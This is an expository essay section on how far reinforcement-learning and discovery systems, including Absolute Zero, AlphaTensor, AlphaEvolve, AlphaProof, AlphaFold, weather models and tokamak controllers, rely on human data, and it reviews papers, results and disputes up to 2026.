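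### Habits learned from text

Two models can also respond very differently to the same RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did poorly at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%.

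The team found that Qwen already had some useful habits before RL, especially checking its results and abandoning approaches that weren't working. Llama rarely did either. After the researchers trained Llama on examples of these and two other habits (setting subgoals and working backwards from the target), RL brought it up to Qwen's level. The examples worked just as well when all their final answers were wrong. Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, didn't help. Further pretraining on web pages about mathematics, chosen and reworked to bring out these habits, also brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

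These habits let a model search for a solution within a single answer. AlphaZero's programmers wrote its search procedure by hand. Language models can learn something similar from examples, which may be one reason RL works so well on them.

A model may not need much text before RL starts to help. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters benefited from RL after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, about 1% of what GPT-3 received. Its score on school maths problems rose from roughly 2% to 18%, although some repeat runs failed. For harder problems, the choice of pretraining text mattered more than model size.

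### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero still depended on people for its questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed most of this dependence by having one model both propose programming tasks and solve them. (Several of the same researchers had worked with Yue on the sceptical study.)

Each task involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, so that an input of 4 gives 11. The model may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives 11, or write the program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code to find the correct result and check the model's answer.

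The model earns 1 point for a correct solution. For proposing a task, it earns 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which it solves that task, except that it earns nothing if it never solves the task. If it succeeds in two attempts out of eight, it earns 0.75 for the proposal, and if it always succeeds, it earns nothing. This is an automatic curriculum like those in XLand, but here the model writes the tasks itself and can use anything it has learned about programming.

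This training raised a 7-billion-parameter code model's average score on programming and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people, scored 48.6. The maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though this training used only code. Models trained on human maths problems did better on the maths tests, scoring up to 45.8.

Zhao and colleagues' description "zero data" applies only to the RL stage, in which the model received no human questions, answers or worked solutions apart from one trivial program that returns its input unchanged. The team says even this program wasn't necessary. But people had written the model's instructions and the text used in pretraining, and had designed the three types of task and the Python language. The gains also depended on the starting model, rising from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter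 model to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, less than it did from RL on human problems.

A fixed starting model may also run out of useful training material to generate. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero, a successor that trains one copy of a model to set problems and another to solve them, stopped improving after a few rounds. *G-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to open-ended writing and warns that models can deteriorate if they train repeatedly on their own output without careful filtering.

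No program can mark open-ended writing, so *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a third model as a judge. It avoids human ratings by assuming that some answers are better because of how they were produced. For instance, an answer the solver built up in parts should be better than one it wrote in a single go. The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods it was compared with got worse after two. It beat them by an average of 8.0 points on tasks without checkable answers and 4.2 on tasks with them. The assumption can be wrong in particular cases, but it seems to hold often enough to be useful.

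### How much do companies spend on RL?

R1-Zero's RL stage was cheap. DeepSeek reports that it took 101,000 GPU-hours, or about $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the stage at 3.75% of pretraining compute. Spending has since grown. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives $2.6 million for RL on the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. The larger figure is about 13 times DeepSeek's, although the companies may have counted their costs differently. Xiaomi's figures don't show what share of total training went to RL.

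The best share of computation to give RL may rise as models grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that it is most efficient to give RL about 20% of the computation for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. These models are tiny by commercial standards, so the trend may not hold for the largest ones. The same study found that a model with a lower pretraining loss earns more reward after a given amount of RL, so RL doesn't remove the need for good pretraining.

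Developers can also forecast RL results better than they could in 2020. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes a training recipe whose early progress closely predicted its final performance. But different RL methods levelled off at different scores, so a laboratory can't make up for a poor method just by training longer.

Companies are expanding the environments too. In 2025 DeepSeek wrote that it had done little RL on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. Xiaomi's report describes a system that produces programming tasks for agents in bulk, with RL running on thousands of GPUs at once.

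### Which parts of the old programme came back?

RL on language models has brought back learning from one's own attempts, with rewards that nobody has to assign by hand. Absolute Zero and its successors have also revived the automatic curriculum, but none of these systems starts from random weights. Pretraining makes rewards much easier to find, but Yue and colleagues think it also tends to keep the model close to what it already does during RL, because an answer unlike anything in the pretraining text is usually nonsense and gets no reward. They suggest that longer interaction with an environment could help the model move further away.

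One recent project does start from random parameters. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and Li (2026) train two networks together. One proposes short programs for a simple general-purpose computer, and the other learns to predict the bytes those programs output. Neither trains on text or any other natural data.

| System | Starting network | Source of tasks | What checks the result |
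|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random | Games against itself | The rules of the game |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretrained on human text | Mostly people | Known answers and code tests |
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained on human text | The model, within three types chosen by people | A Python interpreter |
| Self-play pretraining | Random | A second network | The programs' actual output |

As Cowsik and colleagues used more computation, their network became predictably better at modelling several kinds of natural data it had never trained on, and it showed some in-context learning. Since the programs can in principle produce any pattern a computer can, this approach isn't limited to a small set of shapes and rules, as XLand was. But the team presents it only as a proof of concept, and a steadily falling prediction error doesn't mean the network can do anything useful yet.

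## Do mathematical systems still learn without human data?

Mathematics ought to suit learning from scratch, because a program can check many answers and proofs without human help, much as it can score a game of Go. In 2022 DeepMind began applying AlphaZero's method to mathematics and programming, and its early systems in these fields used no human examples. Their successors mostly rely on language models, as do the systems behind the best-known mathematical results of 2026. A few small projects still start from only axioms.

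### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the answer. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, set out his seven products, which include these two:

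p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

The sum of p₁ and p₂ is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top-right entry of the answer. This alone doesn't reduce the number of multiplications, but Strassen's method uses p₁ again in the bottom-right entry and p₂ again in the top-left one, and such reuse brings the total down to seven. The method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

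Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such methods into a single-player game. They trained AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero, to play it. The game starts with a three-dimensional table T. The cell T_ijk contains 1 if the product of entry i of the first matrix and entry j of the second belongs in entry k of the answer, and 0 otherwise. On each move the player chooses three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and the program updates every cell:

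T_ijk ← T_ijk − u_i v_j w_k

Each move represents one multiplication. The list u gives a combination of entries from the first matrix, v gives a combination from the second, and w determines where their product goes in the answer. The player loses a point for each move and wins when every cell is 0. For 2×2 matrices, the table starts with eight 1s. The ordinary method removes them one at a time, which takes eight moves. Strassen's method takes seven because some of its moves change several cells at once. Any winning game gives a correct method, so nobody has to check the result by hand.

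For most interesting matrix sizes there are more than 10¹² possible moves, so AlphaTensor's network proposes a sample of them for the tree search to examine. The agent learned from its own games and from 5 million artificial examples. Finding moves that empty a given table is hard, but a program can easily pick moves at random and add them up to get a table that those moves would empty. Training on both sources worked much better than training on either alone, although the random tables had different properties from the real ones. AlphaTensor therefore learned from demonstrations, but they contained no human knowledge of how to multiply matrices.

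AlphaTensor found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 76 multiplications, down from the previous best of 80. For two 4×4 matrices it needed 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, which uses just the numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. In standard arithmetic it matched the 49 multiplications of Strassen's algorithm and found more than 14,000 different ways of doing so.

A year later DeepMind used a similar approach to write short computer programs. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, which builds a program one processor instruction at a time. It earns reward for sorting test lists correctly and for making the program short or fast. AlphaDev learned from scratch to sort three items in 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version, and five items in 42, compared with 46.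 For four items it only matched the human version.

For three items, one part of the usual method finds the smallest of A, B and C. Comparing A with B is enough, because an earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C. The improvement is tiny, but LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, adopted AlphaDev's routines in its standard C++ library.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

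In December 2023 DeepMind introduced a different kind of search, FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). FunSearch pairs a pretrained language model with a program that scores its suggestions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version built on Gemini 2.0 models. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs and repeatedly shows some of the better ones to a language model, which suggests changes. An evaluator runs and scores each new program, and promising ones join the collection.

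According to Google DeepMind (2025), people gave AlphaEvolve a minimal code skeleton, which it developed into a numerical optimisation program through 15 rounds of changes. That program then found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications.

The 47 and 48 are records for different problems. A method that works modulo 2 can fail with ordinary numbers, because leftover terms such as 2ab disappear only modulo 2. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that it also gives exact answers for real matrices, but the intermediate steps still use complex numbers. Dumas and colleagues then converted it into a version that uses only whole numbers and fractions.

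| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Arithmetic in which it works |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen's method, used twice (1969) | 49 | Any |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Modulo 2 |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 49 | Standard |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers, including real matrices |
| Dumas and colleagues (2025) | 48 | Any in which division by 2 is possible, so not modulo 2 |

AlphaTensor could not have found either of these 48-multiplication methods, because in standard arithmetic it could use only whole numbers in its moves, and both methods need complex numbers or division by 2. The two methods therefore do not show that a language model outperformed learning from scratch. Fawzi and colleagues had warned that fixing the permitted numbers in advance might rule out efficient methods.

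The 48-multiplication method may not have required AI. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years, but Dumas and colleagues point out that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in 2024. Kaporin used nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical technique. People have also kept improving the method. The first fraction-based version needed 315 additions and similar operations besides its multiplications, and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced these to 204.

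AlphaEvolve's main advantage over AlphaTensor is that it works on a wider range of problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 other mathematical problems, where it equalled the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. AlphaTensor could play only the game it was built for, so somebody would have had to design and train a new agent for each of those problems.

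This range seems to come partly from what the language model has learned from people. FunSearch needed millions of suggestions from small models and did no better with larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and it improves as the underlying model does. People also contribute directly. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), users have to supply a description of the problem and a starting program, among other things, and experts spent many months discovering which goals and constraints led to valid solutions. The starting program can itself be the product of serious research. For *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers had AlphaEvolve modify their own optimisation program, each run of which took about five hours, and then verified the result separately in exact arithmetic.

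### Geometry from synthetic proofs

AlphaGeometry was trained without human proofs because too few existed in a form that a computer could read. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a program generate millions of theorems about points, lines and circles, along with their proofs. They then trained a language model from scratch on these, without any ordinary text.

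AlphaGeometry's language model works with a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts using rules of geometry written by people. The engine can get stuck when a proof needs something that isn't in the diagram. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, it helps to add the midpoint of the third side, because a line from there to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two matching halves. The language model suggests which of the endless possible points to try. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 recent olympiad-level problems.

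Its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, has a language model based on Gemini. DeepMind's 2024 announcement described this model as trained from scratch on a larger set of synthetic proofs, so it seems to have used Gemini's design but not what Gemini had learned from human text. AlphaGeometry 2 changed less from its predecessor than the later system in any other pair compared here.

### How AlphaProof learned

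AlphaProof covers more of mathematics, and it used human data at almost every stage. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A user builds a proof with *tactics*, short commands that change what remains to be proved. For example, to prove "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true", a user can apply one tactic to assume that P and Q are true and another to split the goal into proving Q and proving P. Both then follow from the assumption.

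Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, trained the system in several steps:

1. They pretrained a network with 3 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. They trained it to imitate people, using about 300,000 examples of a tactic and the situation in which somebody had used it. These came from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs.
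3. A version of Gemini translated about 1 million human problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with several translations of each problem. Experts had translated about 2,500 problems by hand to get this started.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, using a tree search based on AlphaZero's. Lean checked the results, and the network trained on its successful attempts.

AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score better. If a tactic splits a goal into parts that need three and five more tactics, the resulting position scores −5 rather than −8, because only the longest branch counts. This encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

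AlphaZero could practice a board game by playing itself from a single starting position, but a theorem prover needs a supply of statements to prove. Nearly all of AlphaProof's came from people's problems, translated into precise statements. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it. The translations took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof spent learning from them.

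Human proofs also remained part of the training, as human games had in AlphaStar's. Throughout the RL stage, 10% of each batch came from Mathlib.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again after receiving the problem. Gemini imitates 791 examples to write variations on it, such as special cases, generalisations and intermediate results that might help. The process yields hundreds of thousands of statements, and a copy of AlphaProof then runs the same RL on these alone. The table gives the share of problems solved in two test sets. One contains past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and the other contains problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

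| Average computation per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two or three days, far longer than the students had. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Gemini generated hundreds of possible answers for problems that required an answer as well as a proof. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of these and then worked on the rest.

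The result is strong evidence that RL can take a prover well beyond the human proofs it has imitated, but not that a prover doesn't need those proofs. Hubert and colleagues describe pretraining as essential for learning from the much smaller amount of Lean data.

### From the Olympiad to 722 manuscripts

At the 2025 IMO, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with proofs written in ordinary language, and no expert had to translate the problems into a formal language first. DeepMind used a version of Gemini, having used a specialised prover the year before.

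A model trained on the mathematical literature may find an answer there rather than work it out. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found the solutions in existing papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about, which was useful but not a discovery. AlphaTensor couldn't have found its results this way because it wasn't trained on papers.

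In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that solutions to the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years and carried a $1 million prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, an unreleased model developed the solution in 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it.

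People were also close to a solution. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation were true, the proof would have drawn on unpublished human work on the same problem as well as on general training text.

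On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the error to OpenAI's own audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

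Most of the collection still lacks a complete computer check. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. According to Fakti.bg, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. Even with a Lean proof, people have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and judge whether the result matters.

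OpenAI has published little about how it trained the model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its ability came from human text and how much from RL. The model may also have posed some of its own questions. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspected this because some questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this.

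### Starting from the axioms

Minimo is the clearest attempt to learn mathematics without human proofs, text or problems. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) gave it only the axioms of a subject and a formal language for writing statements. A single network, starting from random parameters, both proposes conjectures and guides the search for their proofs. Its first conjectures are random, but the program blocks symbols that would break the language's rules, so every conjecture is well-formed. Minimo is trained to propose conjectures that are hard for it but still provable, which gives it an automatic curriculum like Absolute Zero's.

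Minimo learned to propose harder true statements and to prove more of them in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. This shows that a prover can start learning from axioms alone, but the problems it solved are much easier than olympiad problems. One difficulty is that a statement can be hard to prove without being worth proving. Proving a long chain of "if" and "or" may take many steps without helping the prover with prime numbers. Clune had the same trouble deciding which simulated worlds were worth generating, and Hubert and colleagues still regard mathematical taste as an open problem.

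### What each system took from people

| System | Human demonstrations | Human text | Human problem statements | Formal rules written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | No: its own games and random examples | No | Yes: which matrices to multiply | Rules of the game |
| AlphaDev (2023) | No | No | Yes: sorting and a few other tasks | Processor instructions and tests |
| FunSearch (2023) | Only those in its text | Yes | Yes | A scoring program |
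| AlphaEvolve (2025) | A starting program, and those in its text | Yes | Yes | A scoring program |
| AlphaGeometry (2024) | No: generated proofs | No | Only for testing | Rules of geometry |
| AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | No: generated proofs | Apparently not, although based on Gemini | Only for testing | Rules of geometry |
| AlphaProof (2024) | Yes: proofs from Mathlib | Yes | Yes: about 1 million | Lean |
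| Language models at the 2025 IMO and in OpenAI's 2026 work | Those in their text; others undisclosed | Yes | Yes, though the 2026 model may have posed some | Not needed to write a proof; Lean checked some in 2026 |
| Minimo (2024) | No | No | No | Axioms and a formal language |

Some mathematical systems learn without human demonstrations or text, and a few have beaten the best human results. All of them work in small, well-defined areas. The systems with the widest range use human text, and AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve also depend on people to supply their problems. The later systems also had more computation and better networks, so comparing them with the earlier ones can't isolate the effect of human data.

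AlphaGeometry and Minimo both trained on theorems that a program generated, but only AlphaGeometry reached olympiad level. The subject may explain much of the difference. Olympiad geometry uses the same few kinds of object, so a random theorem about points and circles has a fair chance of resembling a real problem. In mathematics as a whole, random statements are much less likely to resemble anything a mathematician would ask, so human problems are harder to replace.

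## Do scientific systems still learn without human data?

Unlike board games and pure mathematics, the natural sciences have measurements as a source of data. People build a thermometer and decide where to put it, but its reading depends on the air. A forecaster's written report is human data, because it depends on what the forecaster thought and chose to write. Most specialised scientific models learn from measurements and use no human text. However, few of them use RL, and the newer systems meant to plan research are built on language models.

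### Proteins, weather and DNA

The best-known specialised models use *supervised learning*, in which every training example comes with the right answer.

| Model | What it receives | What it predicts | Where the right answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | A protein's sequence and related sequences | The positions of the protein's atoms | Laboratory measurements of protein structures |
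| GraphCast (2022) | The world's weather now and six hours ago | The weather six hours ahead | A reconstruction of 39 years of weather |
| WeatherNext 3 (2026) | Recent weather maps and satellite images | The weather up to 15 days ahead | Reconstructions, satellites, weather stations, ships and buoys |
| AlphaGenome (2026) | Up to a million letters of DNA | Thousands of measures of what the DNA does | Laboratory tests on human and mouse cells |

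Like GPT-3, these models take no actions and earn no reward, so they have no need to explore.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. According to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, the public Protein Data Bank held about 180,000 structures for some 55,000 proteins, while biologists knew almost 220 million protein sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the known structures to predict the others. Related proteins from other organisms help with the prediction, because if two distant positions in the chain tend to change together as proteins evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

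In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Jumper's co-authors included David Silver, who had led AlphaZero, but AlphaFold 2 used no self-play. It did produce some of its own training data. The team used a trained network to predict about 350,000 unknown structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these together with the measured structures.

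People influence AlphaFold 2 mainly through what biologists chose to study and could measure. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, report that experimentally determined structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. Jumper's team sampled proteins with many close relatives less often so that well-studied families would not dominate. The network also has strong priors about geometry, but its training data doesn't record how biologists reason about proteins.

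*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. The review *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction* describes AlphaFold 3's training data as a vast set of known molecular interactions.

Weather models depend more on human theory. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in 40 six-hour steps, using each prediction as input for the next. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues found it more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures (*GraphCast*, 2022). It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. ERA5 combines observations with short forecasts from a physics-based model, so GraphCast's training data came partly from equations that physicists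 had written.

GraphCast can also learn ERA5's mistakes. In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) noticed that on about 7% of days, GraphCast's 06:00 UTC temperatures over the Ethiopian Highlands were up to 5°C lower than ERA5's. GraphCast's temperatures were closer to the truth. ERA5 had combined some stations' readings with a forecast for a different time. Its software rejects readings that differ from the forecast by more than 7.5°C, but some of the mistimed ones got through. GraphCast had mostly learned to ignore these errors, although they still made its forecasts for the region slightly worse.

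Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 3 learns from raw observations as well as reconstructions, so its training data also depends on where people have chosen to put weather stations. Its regional station networks are mostly in Europe and North America, and early versions made badly biased predictions for places like the Andes and the Himalayas. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, largely corrected the bias by adding 2,000 imaginary stations per hour at random locations and filling in their readings from the reconstructions.

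ECMWF is trying to do without reconstructions. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a prototype that is trained only on observations and now produces forecasts in real time. AI-DOP learns to forecast without a physics-based model, much as MuZero learned to search without the rules of the game. It is still experimental and uses only some of the available observations.

AlphaGenome predicts laboratory measurements from DNA, such as how active a gene is in a certain type of cell. To estimate the effect of a mutation, a researcher runs the model on the normal and the altered sequence and compares the predictions. For example, AlphaGenome correctly predicted that a small insertion found in some leukaemia patients makes a gene called *TAL1* more active, though the insertion is 7,500 DNA letters away from the gene. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*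 (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model matched or beat the best alternatives in 25 of 26 tests of predicting a mutation's effect. The model is less reliable at predicting differences between cell types.

People chose which cells and properties to measure, and some of the tests also relied on human judgement. One test used ClinVar, a database in which laboratories and clinicians classify mutations as harmful or benign. The team distilled the final version from earlier ones, partly using artificially mutated DNA, so some of its training data came neither from people nor directly from experiments.

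### Controlling fusion plasma

RL without human demonstrations survives in a few areas of science and engineering where a good simulator exists. The best-known example is the control of a tokamak, a fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place. A controller has to keep adjusting the currents in the magnetic coils to maintain the plasma's position and shape. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller in a simulator and then used it on a real tokamak in Lausanne.

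Other groups have since done the same on other machines. The main difficulty is that no simulator matches a real plasma exactly. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), researchers working on an American tokamak varied the starting temperatures, impurity levels and coil currents between practice runs, which serves the same purpose as procedural generation in games. The controller became less precise outside the range of conditions it had practised. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026), researchers also switched off sensors at random during training so that the controller could cope with missing readings on the same machine.

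RL's advantage over conventional control can be modest. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) compares an RL controller with the PID controller already in use on a Chinese machine. PID is a standard formula that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. In simulation, the RL controller was about as accurate but needed less effort from the coils. The team then ran it successfully on the real machine.

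RL may be more useful when the task changes partway through. As a tokamak starts up, the plasma first rests against a solid surface and later moves away from it. Conventional systems switch control rules at that point. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) describes a single policy that learned to handle both phases and the transition between them, though its developers have so far used it only offline.

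These plasma controllers need no recordings of human operators, but they depend on physicists to write the simulator and on engineers to specify the desired plasma. AlphaZero similarly needed no human games but was given the exact rules of chess, whereas a plasma simulator is only approximate.

### The dispute over chip layout

Before manufacturing a chip, engineers decide where to put its large components, such as blocks of memory. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an RL agent, later named AlphaChip, could do this in under six hours, producing layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. The agent places one component at a time on a grid and receives a reward only after placing the last one.

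Other chip-design researchers doubted that RL was responsible for the results. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's released code with several alternatives, including simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and accepts some harmful changes early on to avoid getting stuck. The team found that older methods often matched or beat Google's code.

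AlphaChip's developers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected mainly that the critics had not run the method as intended, because they had used far less computation and skipped pretraining. Pretraining here means practice on other chips, so it involves no human text. It matters to the argument because an agent that can reuse earlier experience should beat a method that starts afresh on every chip.

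Cheng and colleagues later updated their assessment to cover the AlphaChip release, testing it both trained from scratch and fine-tuned. They also strengthened the simulated annealing and used commercial software to measure the power, speed and area of the finished designs. They still list AlphaChip's pretraining method and its ability to handle larger designs as unconfirmed. Google has used AlphaChip to help design several generations of its TPUs, which is good evidence that it is useful. But this can't show that RL is better than the alternatives, because outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's chips.

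Some researchers now want to bring human examples back. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that the quality of a layout depends on many things, including wire length, the space left for wires and power supply. A simple reward formula will miss some of these, so the paper proposes learning the reward from layouts by human experts. OpenAI had a similar reason for learning InstructGPT's reward from people.

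### Research assistants built on language models

AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure, but it can't suggest which protein to study or explain why the structure would matter. A system that plans research needs information about what others have tried, and it has to propose explanations and ways to test them. Scientific papers contain much of the knowledge this requires, so developers of general research systems start with language models.

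*Scientist World* (2026) traces automated discovery from search inside well-defined problems, as in AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, to the use of language models to search more open problems, as in AlphaEvolve. Developers now build "AI scientists" intended to work across whole fields. *InternAgent-1.5* (2026) presents one such system and reports that it can carry out complete experiments, both on a computer and in a laboratory.

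*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that investigates a problem in repeated cycles and lets a scientist redirect it between them. With a scientist's guidance, it built a program that predicts the effects of mutations on proteins and ranked second when compared with 106 existing predictors. It also built the highest-scoring model on StarEmbed, an astronomical dataset.

The guided version did better than the fully autonomous systems in the protein test, but the developers acknowledge that the systems used different underlying models and research budgets, so the scientist's guidance may not explain the difference. The developers also produced the rankings themselves, and these need independent confirmation. Even if the rankings are confirmed, building a better predictor for an existing test is easier to score than choosing an important question.

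In that example, a general system planned the work that produced a specialised predictor. An assistant can also use existing specialised models as tools, for instance by sending a protein sequence to AlphaFold and using the predicted structure to choose its next experiment. Language models therefore don't make models trained on measurements obsolete, and may lead scientists to use those specialised models more.

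Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that the text used to train language models leaves out much of what laboratory scientists know, such as practical techniques they never write down and experiments that failed. They add that training on human preferences pushes a model's answers towards the consensus, which could seriously hinder the search for something new. Among other remedies, they propose using scientific simulations to check a model's work during training. That would give language models some of the feedback that plasma controllers already get.

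### Choosing experiments without reading about them

A program does not necessarily need human text to choose its own experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, cites a 2018 study by Anjana Talapatra and colleagues on choosing experiments in the search for new materials. Programs of this kind fit statistical models to existing measurements, then use the models to decide what to test next.

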